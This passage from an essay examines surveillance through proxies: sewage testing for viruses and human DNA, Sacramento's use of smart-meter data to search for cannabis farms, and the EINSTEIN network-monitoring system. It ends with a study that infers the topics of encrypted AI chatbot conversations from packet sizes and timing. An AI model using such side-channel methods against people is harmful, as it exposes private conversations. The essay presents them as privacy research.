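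Those 27 sites serve 13 million people, or almost half a million each on average. At that size, a positive result means a virus is circulating somewhere in a city. Officials can warn hospitals, but they can't tell who is infected.

Sewage sampled further up the pipes comes from fewer people. The University of California, San Diego, used 68 samplers to monitor 239 campus buildings, including residences housing 7,614 people. *Rapid, Large-Scale Wastewater Surveillance and Automated Reporting System Enable Early Detection* describes an automatic system that alerted residents when their building's sewage contained the Covid virus and encouraged them to take a free test, though they could ignore the alert.

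In August 2020, the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in sewage from Likins Hall, a dormitory with 311 students, according to Planetizen's *Coronavirus Wastewater Testing Yields Positive Results at Universities*. The next day, environmental scientist Ian Pepper's team tested the dormitory's sewage five more times and found the virus each time, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *COVID-19 is Threatening the In-Person Semester. Can Wastewater Testing Help Save It* (2020). The university then tested the residents individually. Two students tested positive and went into quarantine elsewhere, after which the sewage tested negative. *COVID-19 containment on a college campus via wastewater-based epidemiology* (2021) later reported three infected people in total, two of them without symptoms.

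This was probably a good use of the technique. Students without symptoms would have had little reason to get tested, and the university may well have prevented an outbreak. Other colleges followed, and by January 2021 more than 210 around the world were monitoring their sewage, according to *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 on College Campuses*. But although the sewage itself identified nobody, it showed the university whom to swab, and linking the result to particular students took only a day or so and about 300 swabs.

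The Hong Kong government used the same kind of result to confine people. According to the official notice *To Kwa Wan restricted area set* (2021), it sealed off two residential buildings at 7 p.m. on 9 February 2021. The buildings had no recent confirmed cases, but their sewage had tested positive. Residents had to take a test before 2 a.m. and stay inside until officials knew most of the results. Anyone who had spent more than two hours in the buildings in the previous two weeks also had to be tested, even if they had since left.

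A similar declaration for one housing block in April 2022, *Government makes "restriction-testing declaration" and issues compulsory testing notice*, made breaking the confinement punishable by a fine of HK$50,000 and six months in prison, whereas the San Diego students only received a notification.

Even a city-wide sewage sample protects privacy less than it seems to, because a team can follow the sewer's branches back toward the source. Researchers in Wisconsin found a strange Covid variant in sewage from a central treatment plant and traced it by testing which pipe carried the signal at each junction. MassCPR's *How scientists traced a mysterious covid case back to six toilets* describes several false leads, including a visit to a dog park to collect samples. After about 50 manholes, the researchers reached a single company.

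The investigators needed luck and a very distinctive virus that one person kept shedding for a long time. An ordinary infection would have faded, or turned up in too many pipes at once. Still, investigators can change the number of people upstream after an alarm by moving the sampler.

### Human DNA in the bottle

So far the testing has been only for the virus, but untargeted sequencing also picks up genetic material from the people who used the toilets. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), a proposal for a sequencing network covering US ports of entry and major river basins, argued that this was no threat because, although a clinical sample can identify the patient, the mixing in sewage "precludes the identification of specific human genomes".

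Whitmore, McCauley and colleagues (2023), in *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture*, give reasons for doubt. They had sequenced DNA from seawater and beach sand in Florida to study sea turtles and their diseases. When they compared the old data with the human genome, they found human DNA in every sample. The open-water samples contained nearly as much human DNA as turtle DNA, although the sites were not next to any city.

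The team then deliberately looked for human DNA. In an Irish river, they found almost none near the source and increasing amounts as the water flowed through the town of Arklow. They recovered it from footprints on a beach, but not from sand on an island closed to the public. They also found it in air from occupied rooms in a veterinary hospital, but not in air from empty rooms.

The researchers sequenced seven samples, including two controls, with a machine that reads long stretches of DNA. The longest human stretch was almost 149,000 bases (the letters of the genetic code), so the DNA was much better preserved than one might expect. They could work out broad ancestry, which matched that of the volunteers who had supplied the footprints and room air. They also found seven mutations associated with conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Enriching a water sample for human genes raised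 the human share to 48% of the DNA sequenced.

They did not identify a named individual from a mixture, though they thought that targeted sequencing could. *Forensic identification using airDNA* notes that the gene regions they used to measure human DNA are unsuitable for forensic identification. The nearest thing to a demonstration is an earlier study, described in *Incomplete human reference genomes can drive false sex biases*, that matched human DNA fragments in stool data to genetic profiles from the same people's blood. However, each stool sample came from one person, and the team already had the blood profiles. *nf-core/detaxizer*, which compares software for removing human sequences, notes that identification requires the donor's genome for comparison, which lowers the practical risk but doesn't remove it.

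"Precludes" is therefore too strong, although it is probably close to the truth today for a city's sewage. The word looks much less accurate for sewage from a house or a small office, and the databases an investigator could compare samples against keep growing.

### Scrubbing the data

The CDC, the US national public health agency, receives data from more than 1,000 sewage monitoring sites each week. It does not publish results from areas with fewer than 3,000 people, from single facilities or from tribal communities unless the local authorities approve. Software removes human genetic sequences before the agency uses the data. The CDC acknowledges a "small, theoretical chance" of matching fragments to a person, but says it cannot do so itself because it has no DNA profiles of individuals.

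These protections are real but incomplete. The rules on small places restrict only what the CDC displays to the public, so a local health department that samples a nursing home still has the result. The agency says that sampling covers enough people to prevent results from being linked to an individual, but it also has a publication rule for single facilities, where that may not be true. The CDC has no DNA profiles, but this is less reassuring once data are public, because other organisations have them.

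Filtering software can also miss human DNA. PHA4GE's *Data Sharing*, a guide for public health laboratories, recommends removing every sequence that matches a standard human reference genome. But the stool study had also filtered its data in a conventional way, and enough human DNA remained to identify people. *Incomplete human reference genomes* reports that when researchers filtered 343 of those samples against two reference genomes, they could no longer make the matches. This extra filtering takes little effort, which is a good reason to do it before publishing any data.

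In *Operational criteria for the ethical justification of wastewater surveillance*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose removing much of the human DNA before sequencing, so that there is less to delete afterwards. They also want short retention periods and community participation in deciding whether to monitor at all. They warn that at small sites, such as dormitories and aircraft, sewage monitoring becomes hard to distinguish from personal surveillance.

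They are right to include the option of not monitoring. They cite a university that paused its weekly dormitory sewage testing because the results lagged behind the compulsory saliva tests students were already taking. None of the DNA safeguards would have made any difference to the confined residents in Hong Kong. The test found a virus, as intended, and confining the residents required only their building's address, not their DNA.

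Identifying an address can also harm the people there as a group. Sun and colleagues mention sewage monitoring in prisons, migrant workers' dormitories and low-income housing, and the risk of stigma when officials single such places out. A 2026 study of HIV in Texas sewage, *Statewide multi-year wastewater sequencing reveals dual origins of HIV-1 signal*, withheld the names of cities as well as sites for this reason.

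### Choosing what to test for

Whoever runs a sewage programme also chooses which substances to test for. Kitchener and Davenport (2025) reported that senior officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had asked its scientists that year whether they could detect the abortion drug mifepristone in wastewater. The scientists answered that the agency had no approved method but could develop one. A letter from 25 Republican members of Congress, who said they were concerned about contamination of the water supply, seems to have prompted the request. In June 2026, 14 state attorneys general pressed the agency to look harder for the drug, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP attorneys general demand abortion pill water safety tests from EPA* (2026).

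The EPA has also put mifepristone and oral contraceptives on a list of 374 drugs that it recommends testing for in drinking water. In *Wyden Blasts Trump EPA Over New Drinking Water Rules*, Senator Ron Wyden's office attacked the decision and warned of surveillance.

Some American states ban abortion and others allow it, so chemistry alone cannot settle whether mifepristone belongs on a list of dangerous things. Testing a city's drinking water for the drug would not identify anyone who had taken it. But a positive result in sewage from a single dormitory like Likins Hall would suggest that one of about 300 students had taken it. The laboratory might be able to run that test on a sample it had collected to look for a virus.

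## Electricity meters and the search for cannabis farms

Police in Sacramento, California, used electricity meters to look for cannabis being grown indoors. Indoor growing takes powerful lamps that stay on for much of the day, so police treated high electricity use as a proxy. The meters could not detect cannabis itself, whereas a radiation detector responds to radiation and a virus test responds to the virus.

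For about a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility with about 650,000 customers, searched customer records for homes with high electricity use and gave the results to police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers sued to stop the programme, counts more than 33,000 tips. In November 2025, a judge ruled that SMUD had broken a state privacy law.

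### From a zip code to a front door

Growing cannabis indoors affects when a home uses electricity as well as how much. Growers usually light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12, according to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025). SMUD's smart meters record electricity use hourly, so an analyst can see whether a home's use follows such a schedule.

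In about 2014, a police captain worked out the procedure with SMUD. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), a summary accepted by the City but not by SMUD, lists the requests that followed. Officers used a SMUD form with spaces for a customer's name and address, but entered zip codes instead. On one form from July 2017, the space for the customer's name contains a request for all high usage in five zip codes.

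Some of the emails show that the officers had no suspect in mind. In December 2018, one officer hoped SMUD could suggest "a location or two pulling some power". The following March, the same officer wrote, "I'm trying to find a property to start working."

By 2023, a civilian police employee was sending SMUD a request for each zip code about every three months. SMUD replied with the names, addresses and monthly electricity use of every household above a threshold. Zip codes don't follow the city boundary, so the employee deleted the homes outside Sacramento and sent the list back. A SMUD analyst then looked for the 12-hour and 18-hour patterns and returned a much shorter list. The employee removed the customers' names, kept the addresses that officers needed, and passed the list on to them.

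In August 2022, the first list had 1,515 addresses, the second had 595 and the last had 32. The police received the addresses of 920 households outside the city, which an employee then deleted. SMUD could presumably have checked the boundary and sent only the final 32. EFF's count of 33,000 tips probably includes the long early lists. If so, most of those households were never accused, and some were counted more than once.

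The next step depended on how much electricity a household on the final list had used in the month. Those that had used between 2,800 and 8,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) generally got a warning letter. The letter said that somebody might have used the property to grow cannabis illegally, gave the customer 30 days to correct any violation, and asked them to contact a police sergeant. If no one replied, the police usually requested newer data. If a household had used more than 8,000 kWh, the police skipped the letter and investigated, for instance by looking at the house from outside, and sought a search warrant if they found probable cause.

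### The falling threshold

The threshold for suspicion fell by 60% in a little over seven years, based on the dates when each level first appears in the Sacramento police requests that the EFF stipulation lists.

| Date | Monthly use that put a home on the list |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | 7,000 kWh |
| April 2015 | 5,000 kWh |
| April 2017 | 4,000 kWh |
| January 2019 | 3,000 kWh |
| February 2022 | 2,800 kWh |

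The City of Sacramento says the police had to look for smaller loads because growers had switched to more efficient equipment to avoid detection. That is plausible, and it shows a general weakness of proxies. Electricity use is only a proxy for growing cannabis, and growers can reduce it without growing less. Each time growers improved their lamps, the police could keep finding them only by adding more ordinary homes to the list.

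The emails also suggest a simpler motive. In May 2016, an officer who had set the minimum at 5,000 kWh told a SMUD analyst that he would happily go lower "to capture more", as long as the lower figure still almost guaranteed a cannabis farm. By April 2019, the analyst was sending four addresses from one zip code with the comment, "This is scraping the bottom of the barrel". That month, officers asked for all the homes between 3,000 and 3,999 kWh. In 2020, a sheriff's deputy from the surrounding county requested homes using between 1,000 and 3,000 kWh. SMUD sent him 21 addresses, all above 2,000 kWh.

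### Homes that use a lot of power

According to EFF, SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. One analyst had used 3,500 kWh the previous month, enough to be put on the list. In their notes, the analysts also mentioned other explanations, including a mobile home park and, at several addresses, "bit coin?" They put a question mark beside some homes on a 2022 list to show that heating might be the cause but the pattern was "good enough not to delete".

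Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor, uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. EFF published his account of two visits by county sheriff's deputies. On the first, at about 9 p.m., he refused to let them in without a warrant, and one pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On the second, two deputies accused him of growing cannabis and told him that SMUD had reported his high use. When he again asked for a warrant, one put a hand on his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him. Nguyen says he has never grown cannabis, and that SMUD later admitted giving the deputies his data.

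SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) argued that Nguyen was not a SMUD ratepayer and that none of the people suing had experienced the data sharing they challenged. The judge still ruled for Nguyen and a second resident, Khurshid Khoja, a lawyer who advises legal cannabis businesses.

### Asian households

EFF also accused SMUD and the police of targeting residents of Asian descent. A SMUD analyst judged one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", and another because "multiple Asians have reported there". The police sent their warning letters only in English and Chinese. According to EFF, one analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood, and a police official deleted the non-Asian names from a list before forwarding it to investigators. The city imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners over two years, more than 85% of it on owners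 of Asian descent.

SMUD denied editing its lists to leave only "Asian sounding names". That denial doesn't address the allegation about the police official, who worked for the City. SMUD also pointed out that the residents' own expert conceded that smart meter data can't reveal anyone's race, and said the residents had nearly abandoned the discrimination claim. The court ruled only on search and privacy claims, so it did not decide whether there was discrimination.

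The analysts' notes are stronger evidence of biased policing than the share of fines, which could also reflect a real difference in who owned the properties with farms. The expert was right about the meters, but an analyst who saw a customer's name and address next to the reading could guess at ethnicity from those. In Washington, somebody had compiled a list of Muslim sites before the radiation vans set out, whereas in Sacramento the meters covered everyone and bias could enter later, when people decided which readings looked suspicious.

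### How many alarms are true

The Sacramento lists make it possible to work out how well a proxy performs. The calculation needs the base rate *p* (here the share of homes that contain a farm), the hit rate *s* (the share of farms that set off the alarm) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of innocent homes that set it off anyway). Then:

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1-p) \times f}$$

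The top line gives the true alarms, and the bottom line gives all alarms, true and false. When farms are rare, *p* is tiny and (1 − *p*) is almost 1, so even a small *f* can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Nobody knows how many homes in Sacramento contained farms, but the formula also works with counts. If electricity use above the threshold counts as an alarm, the August 2022 search produced alarms at 595 homes in the city, of which 32 had a suspicious pattern. Even if all 32 contained farms, and none of the other 563 did, only 5.4% of the alarms would be true, and the rest would be for innocent homes.

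If the proxy raised half as many false alarms and still missed no farms, the share of alarms that were correct would rise to about 10%. If farms were ten times as common and the proxy no better, there would be 320 true alarms and still roughly 563 false ones.

| August 2022 search | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the generous assumption | 32 | 563 | 5.4% |
| Half the false-positive rate | 32 | 282 | 10% |
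| Ten times as many farms | 320 | 563 | 36% |

So a mediocre instrument does fairly well where its target is common, while even a much better one is wrong about nine in ten of the cases it flags where the target is rare.

Two earlier searches in the EFF stipulation, both with a threshold of 3,000 kWh, show that the share of high-use homes with a suspicious pattern depends heavily on how much electricity innocent people are using. In September 2020, 970 city homes were over the threshold, and 76 of them (8%) had a suspicious pattern. In November 2021, 89 homes were over the threshold, and 33 of them (37%) had a suspicious pattern. The number of suspicious homes fell by a little more than half, while the number of other homes over the threshold fell from 894 to 56. Air conditioning probably explains the difference, since the September list covered the hottest part of the year.

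The second test, for a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern, was much more specific than the monthly total. Without it, the police would have had hundreds of homes to look into each quarter. But a suspicious pattern doesn't prove that a home is a cannabis farm, so the true shares were probably lower.

The City of Sacramento reported that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal cannabis farms began with SMUD data. The police clearly relied heavily on the meters, but the figure doesn't measure how often the data led them to a farm. It would be just as high if most of those investigations had found nothing.

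The ratio of innocent to guilty suspects is far worse for the dangers that worry Bostrom and Buterin. Suppose that one of SMUD's 650,000 customers were making a weapon, and that some pattern in the meter data would certainly reveal it but would also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The police would have to investigate about 6,500 innocent households to find the guilty one. Halving the error rate would still leave about 3,250. The police might accept that burden to stop a catastrophe, but they would still be investigating thousands of people, because the meter data would only narrow the list of suspects.

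### The defence

The City argued that illegal farms bring electrical fires, hazardous substances and violent crime into residential streets. It said that much of the harm would already have happened if the police waited for neighbours to complain, and that it knew of no other effective way to find farms early. The argument has merit, because a fire in a house full of overloaded wiring can spread next door. Bostrom makes the same argument for prevention about much greater dangers.

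Its other main argument was that the police never saw anything private. They received monthly totals. SMUD kept the hourly readings, and its analysts returned only the addresses that matched. California courts had already held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity a utility delivers to their home.

SMUD argued that state law required it to share usage data when police asked, that it owned the data, and that customers had agreed to some sharing and could opt out of smart meters. It added that hourly readings are too coarse to reveal much. It also said the residents' expert had long held that readings more than half an hour apart do not invade privacy, and had changed his view for this case.

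### Why the judge said it was not an investigation

California's Public Utilities Code requires publicly owned utilities to keep customers' consumption data confidential. One exception lets them disclose data for an "ongoing investigation", a phrase SMUD had preprinted on its request form. Much of the case concerned whether a search of entire zip codes could qualify as one.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court ruled on 20 November 2025 that it could not. In passages that EFF quotes, she reasoned that the police were regularly requesting information on whole zip codes in the hope of finding evidence, with no report or other sign of a crime. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) also quotes her finding that SMUD knew the requests reflected only the City's general interest in enforcing marijuana laws. At the hearing she had called the practice "a dragnet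 for all the users within a particular zip code".

Under her reasoning, the police must suspect something before they consult the records, regardless of how revealing the readings were. A routine search of everyone for signs of a dangerous thing reverses that order, as does most artifact sensing.

The residents won only part of their case. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, rejected their claim that the programme violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. It also rejected both claims against the City, which had argued that the privacy statute binds only the utility that holds the data, not the police who request it. A third petitioner, the Asian American Liberation Network, lacked standing.

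EFF thinks the constitutional ruling missed the main point, which is that SMUD searched the hourly readings at the police's request and told them what it found. EFF is right, because the police chose the pattern and could tell from an address on the final list roughly how many hours a day something in that house was switched on. Leaving the raw readings with SMUD would have protected the households that didn't match if the police hadn't already received those households' monthly totals.

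Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued the same day as the judgment, ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer data by zip code without an ongoing investigation, and to report back within 60 days. The police had already stopped asking in November 2024, during the lawsuit. Under the order, they can still request the records of a particular house they are investigating. The order doesn't bind courts elsewhere in California, although EFF hopes other utilities will take notice.

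In February 2026, SMUD's *Motion to Strike Plaintiffs' Memo of Costs* (2026) challenged some of the residents' legal costs. In March, the residents' lawyers asked for about $2.09 million in fees, with a hearing set for 24 April. They reported spending more than four years on the case and reviewing nearly 100,000 pages of documents. They also had to subpoena other local governments, because SMUD had kept little of its correspondence with the police. An ordinary customer who received a warning letter would have had little chance of finding out how the police had chosen his house.

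### Smart meters in Naperville

A federal appeals court had considered smart meters seven years earlier, in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, has its own electric utility, which recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. A residents' group sued, and the Seventh Circuit, relying on the thermal imaging decision in *Kyllo*, held that collecting the readings was a search because they reveal what is happening inside a home. But the court found the search reasonable because the city was collecting the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anybody, and its policy was to withhold the data from police unless they had a warrant or court order.

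The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them more accessible to the police. Sacramento's meters took readings hourly, less often than Naperville's, but its police had much easier access to the data. They received lists every few months and, according to EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022), obtained no court orders for them. The two cities had similar meters and differed mainly in who could get the readings and on what terms.

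### Loads too large for a house

The analysts who wrote "bit coin?" beside an address were guessing that somebody was running computers there to mine cryptocurrency. Power use could also point to a hidden AI data centre, and it should work much better at that scale. A home at Sacramento's 2,800 kWh threshold draws just under 4 kilowatts on average, so a data centre drawing 20 megawatts uses as much as about 5,000 such homes. Few sites in any region draw that much, and nearly all are businesses such as factories, whose connections the utility had to plan and build. Inspectors could therefore visit every such site without needing a list of homes.

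An operator could still avoid detection by generating power on site or by hiding the machines in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. The operator could also divide them among many small buildings, though this arrangement would be slower and more awkward to run. To find those buildings, inspectors would have to lower the threshold for electricity use, and they would eventually be checking houses again.

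## Network traffic records and the search for intruders

A smart meter in Sacramento produced one number an hour, while a sensor on a network connection can copy everything that passes through it, including the text of emails. The sensor's operators are usually looking only for intruders or malicious software. How much they learn about the people using the network depends on which parts of the traffic they read and which they keep.

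### What a defender can see

Computers send data in small units called packets. Each packet has a header, which works like the address on an envelope, and a payload, which is the content. A defender who captures full packets has both. Most websites now encrypt the payload so that it can't be read in transit, but the header stays readable because the network needs it to deliver the packet.

A *signature* is a pattern that matches a known threat. Software compares passing traffic with many signatures and raises an alert when one matches. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 2* (2008), which describes a system for protecting government networks, gives the example of a signature for an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. An attacker who renames the attachment freepics2.exe gets past that signature.

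A *flow record* is a log entry for one network connection that lists the two addresses, the times and the volume of data. It is a form of *metadata*, which is data about a communication but not its content. DHS compares it to a telephone company's record of a call, which shows the numbers and the length but not the conversation.

Defenders can also log domain lookups. Before a computer can connect to a website by name, it has to get the site's numerical address from a directory called the Domain Name System. Malware often has to use this directory too, so a lookup can reveal its presence. A log of everybody's lookups also shows which sites each computer tried to reach.

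### One connection on a Tuesday night

This invented flow record comes from an office network.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source address | 192.0.2.41 |
| Destination address | 203.0.113.9 |
| Destination port | 443 (normally encrypted web traffic) |
| Start | Tuesday, 22:47:05 |
| Duration | 31 minutes |
| Data sent | 48 kilobytes |
| Data received | 130 kilobytes |

If the destination is on a list of servers that criminals use to control infected computers, the machine at 192.0.2.41 probably has malware on it. A technician can disconnect and clean the machine without needing to know who uses it.

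Suppose the destination belongs to a helpline that offers text chat to people with gambling problems. The same seven lines then suggest that somebody in the office talked with a counsellor for half an hour late on a Tuesday evening. The record contains no name, but the IT department can find out which computer had that address and who was logged in with one lookup in its logs, as it can with a registered device.

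A month of traffic records reveals more about both intruders and the people who use the network. Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals, so an analyst might look for a connection that recurs every ten minutes, including at weekends. Finding one requires a history of the computer's connections, which also shows when its user starts work, takes lunch and goes home.

A single record can also reveal very little, because many unrelated websites share the same address at a hosting company. A defender who has the domain lookups as well can usually tell which website was visited.

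### EINSTEIN

DHS built the EINSTEIN system to watch traffic between the internet and the US government's civilian agencies. It does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The system grew in stages, and *Information Security* (2016), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, gives the following dates for them.

| Stage | Year | What it reads | What it does |
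|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2003 | Flow records | Lets analysts look for suspicious connections |
| EINSTEIN 2 | 2009 | All passing traffic, compared with signatures | Alerts analysts and captures the matching traffic |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | 2013 | Domain lookups and incoming email at first | Blocks or quarantines what matches |

The second stage scans all traffic but shows analysts only the traffic that set off an alert and related traffic from the same connection. The system promptly deletes its temporary copy of clean traffic. If an alert turns out to be false, staff delete the captured data, record the deletion, and correct or remove the signature.

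The flow records get no such treatment. DHS planned to keep them for up to three years, storage permitting, and they cover every connection, whether or not it matched anything, including those made when members of the public visit an agency's website or send it an email. DHS stated that flow records contain no personal information because they include addresses but nothing else that identifies the people communicating. Lawyers disagree about whether an internet address is personal data. In any case, each agency can obtain its own flow records and generally knows which of its employees was using which computer.

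In the third stage, internet service providers did the filtering under DHS's direction. If malware on a government computer looks up a dangerous domain, the provider sends the connection to a safe server instead. If an incoming email matches a signature, the provider can quarantine it for up to 30 days. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 3* (2013) set no other retention periods, because officials were still working on them.

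These signatures can include a sender's name, an email address or a subject line. DHS argued that it uses such an address only as a marker for a threat, not as information about a person. That argument is reasonable when the attacker invented the address but less convincing when the attacker has broken into a real person's account, because that person's address then goes onto a government list of threats.

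The Privacy Act, a US law on government files about individuals, requires an agency to publish a notice for any collection of records that it searches by name or another personal identifier. DHS concluded that it did not need to publish a notice for EINSTEIN data because it files the data by security incident. For the same reason, it offers individuals no special procedure for correcting the data. The law therefore distinguishes monitoring a thing from monitoring a person by how the agency searches its files, even if an incident file and a file on a person contain the same email.

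DHS also left room for function creep. With approval from senior officials, it may pass information to federal, state or local law enforcement agencies for purposes unrelated to computer security, for instance when the data seem to show that someone broke the law. A login notice warns federal employees that the government may monitor their communications for any lawful purpose, including investigations of misconduct, while notice to the public comes through a privacy policy on a website.

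### How little a signature reads

Defenders reply that signature matching reveals almost nothing about innocent users, and they are largely right about the matching itself. A distinctive string of code from a known virus appears in practically nothing else, so a defender who finds it learns that the virus is present. Software discards traffic that doesn't match before anyone reads it. Signature matching is probably more accurate than drug dogs, and it is close to the contraband-only search that the Supreme Court had in mind when it approved their use.

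Signature matching answers the concern about monitoring people only if the system discards traffic that doesn't match. EINSTEIN's signature matching did this, but the same sensors also produced flow records of everyone's traffic, which DHS kept. A defense that describes only the matching leaves out those records.

Whether this monitoring extends to people also depends on the list of indicators the software searches for. DHS says one kind of indicator is a string of characters that can represent a word or phrase. Software that searches for a string of virus code could as easily search for a political slogan or a journalist's name. The operator can change the target without changing the sensor, just as a laboratory can test a sewage sample for a drug instead of a virus. DHS reviews every indicator before use and says it will not deploy any intended solely to identify or collect personal information.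 But some indicators are classified, so outsiders can't check the whole list.

### What the auditors found

At the time of the 2016 audit, EINSTEIN had 228 sensors and used about 2,300 signatures at any one time. DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the wider programme by the end of the 2014 fiscal year. The auditors checked the signatures against 489 security flaws that became public in 2014 in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office. The signatures covered 29 of the flaws, or about 6%.

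The system did better against sophisticated, persistent attackers. Of 12 such threats, it covered eight reasonably well and four partially. Officials said EINSTEIN was meant mainly for attacks by foreign states, and that agencies had their own tools for common flaws. This defence has some force, but the auditors noted that another signature-based system might add little for agencies that already had one. Only five of the 23 agencies they reviewed were receiving the blocking service.

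GAO also found that DHS had no measure of how accurate or effective the detection was, and so could not describe the system's value. The audit did not review the privacy controls. Anyone weighing the monitoring's benefits against its effects on privacy therefore had no good evidence about either.

The auditors' main technical criticism was that EINSTEIN relied on signatures alone, which cannot catch an attack that nobody has seen before. They recommended adding a way to detect departures from normal network behaviour. DHS had written in 2008 that EINSTEIN 2 would do this using flow records, but officials told the auditors that the system was always meant to rely on signatures.

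The recommendation makes sense for security, but while a signature describes malware, a baseline describes the ordinary activity of the people on the network. The software has to keep monitoring them to keep the baseline current. An employee who starts working at three in the morning because she has a new baby departs from the baseline just as an intruder using her password would.

Encryption creates a similar pressure. A later GAO audit found that the system had improved but still could not scan encrypted traffic. To match signatures inside that traffic, a defender has to decrypt it first, which may expose an employee's messages to her bank or doctor. Otherwise, the defender has to rely on addresses, sizes and times.

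### Sharing what they find

A company that discovers a new attack can help others by sharing the attack's signature, but it may worry about being sued for disclosing customers' data. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address this worry. According to *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the act protects companies from some kinds of liability when they share threat information under its rules, and it authorises them to monitor networks for security purposes.

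Before sharing, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless that information is directly related to a threat. Suppose an attacker breaks into a dentist's email account and uses it to send malware to 40 employees of a company. The company should remove the employees' names before sharing the email, because other defenders don't need them. It can leave in the dentist's address, because other companies will use it to recognise the attack. The company does not break the rule if it passes on personal details that nobody there recognised as personal.

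This filter is sensible for routine sharing and much better than none. But it leaves people unprotected when their data are useful for defence, even if, like the dentist, they did nothing to make the data useful.

The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). After two more short extensions, it is in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The latest extension set the same deadline for EINSTEIN's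 parent programme (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026).

### What telephone records revealed

DHS meant its comparison of flow records to telephone records to be reassuring. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, and officials defended the programme in similar terms. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) quotes President Obama's assurance that the agency was "not looking at content".

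In a study published in 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much such records reveal. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied their phones' call and text logs, which included numbers, times and lengths but no content. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports that the logs covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

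One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local pharmacy and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers concluded that this person probably had a heart rhythm disorder. Another had often called a gun dealer that advertised a particular kind of semi-automatic rifle, as well as the customer support line of a company that makes them, and so probably owned one. Both inferences relied on the combination of calls. No single call would have shown much, since people call pharmacies for all sorts of reasons.

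The researchers could also identify most of the volunteers from their supposedly anonymous logs by using Google searches, other public sources and a paid background-check service, according to The Daily Dot. Replacing the numbers with codes would not necessarily prevent this. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, a later study of records of who contacts whom, found that people's patterns of contact can still identify them much later.

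The study also estimated how many people a search could reach. Under the rules at the time, an NSA analyst who started with one suspect could examine the records of the suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts, a range known as two hops. The researchers estimated that this would include about 25,000 people, the total if everyone had 158 contacts and no two people shared any. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* points out that the records of people two hops away also list everyone they called, so a two-hop search reveals some information about people at the third hop.

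Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers' description of their data as "small and unrepresentative", and they could check many of their inferences only against Facebook profiles. The figure of 25,000 is an extrapolation and could be far off. The two examples don't depend on that figure, however, and they show that a list of numbers can reveal an illness, which undermines the idea that metadata is inherently harmless.

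### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

More recent work shows how much can be learned from traffic even when encryption hides the content completely. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether someone who could observe encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi, could work out what a user was asking an AI chatbot about.

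Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but barely changes its size. An observer can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces, and answers about the same subject tend to produce similar sequences of sizes and times.

To test this, the researchers chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question with an AI model's help. They asked 28 chatbot models each version 100 times, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones from the website Quora. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone, and tested it on phrasings not used in training.

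They scored the results with a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the software flagged). For 17 of the 28 models, the best score was above 97%. The lowest was 71%.

The researchers also projected results for a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

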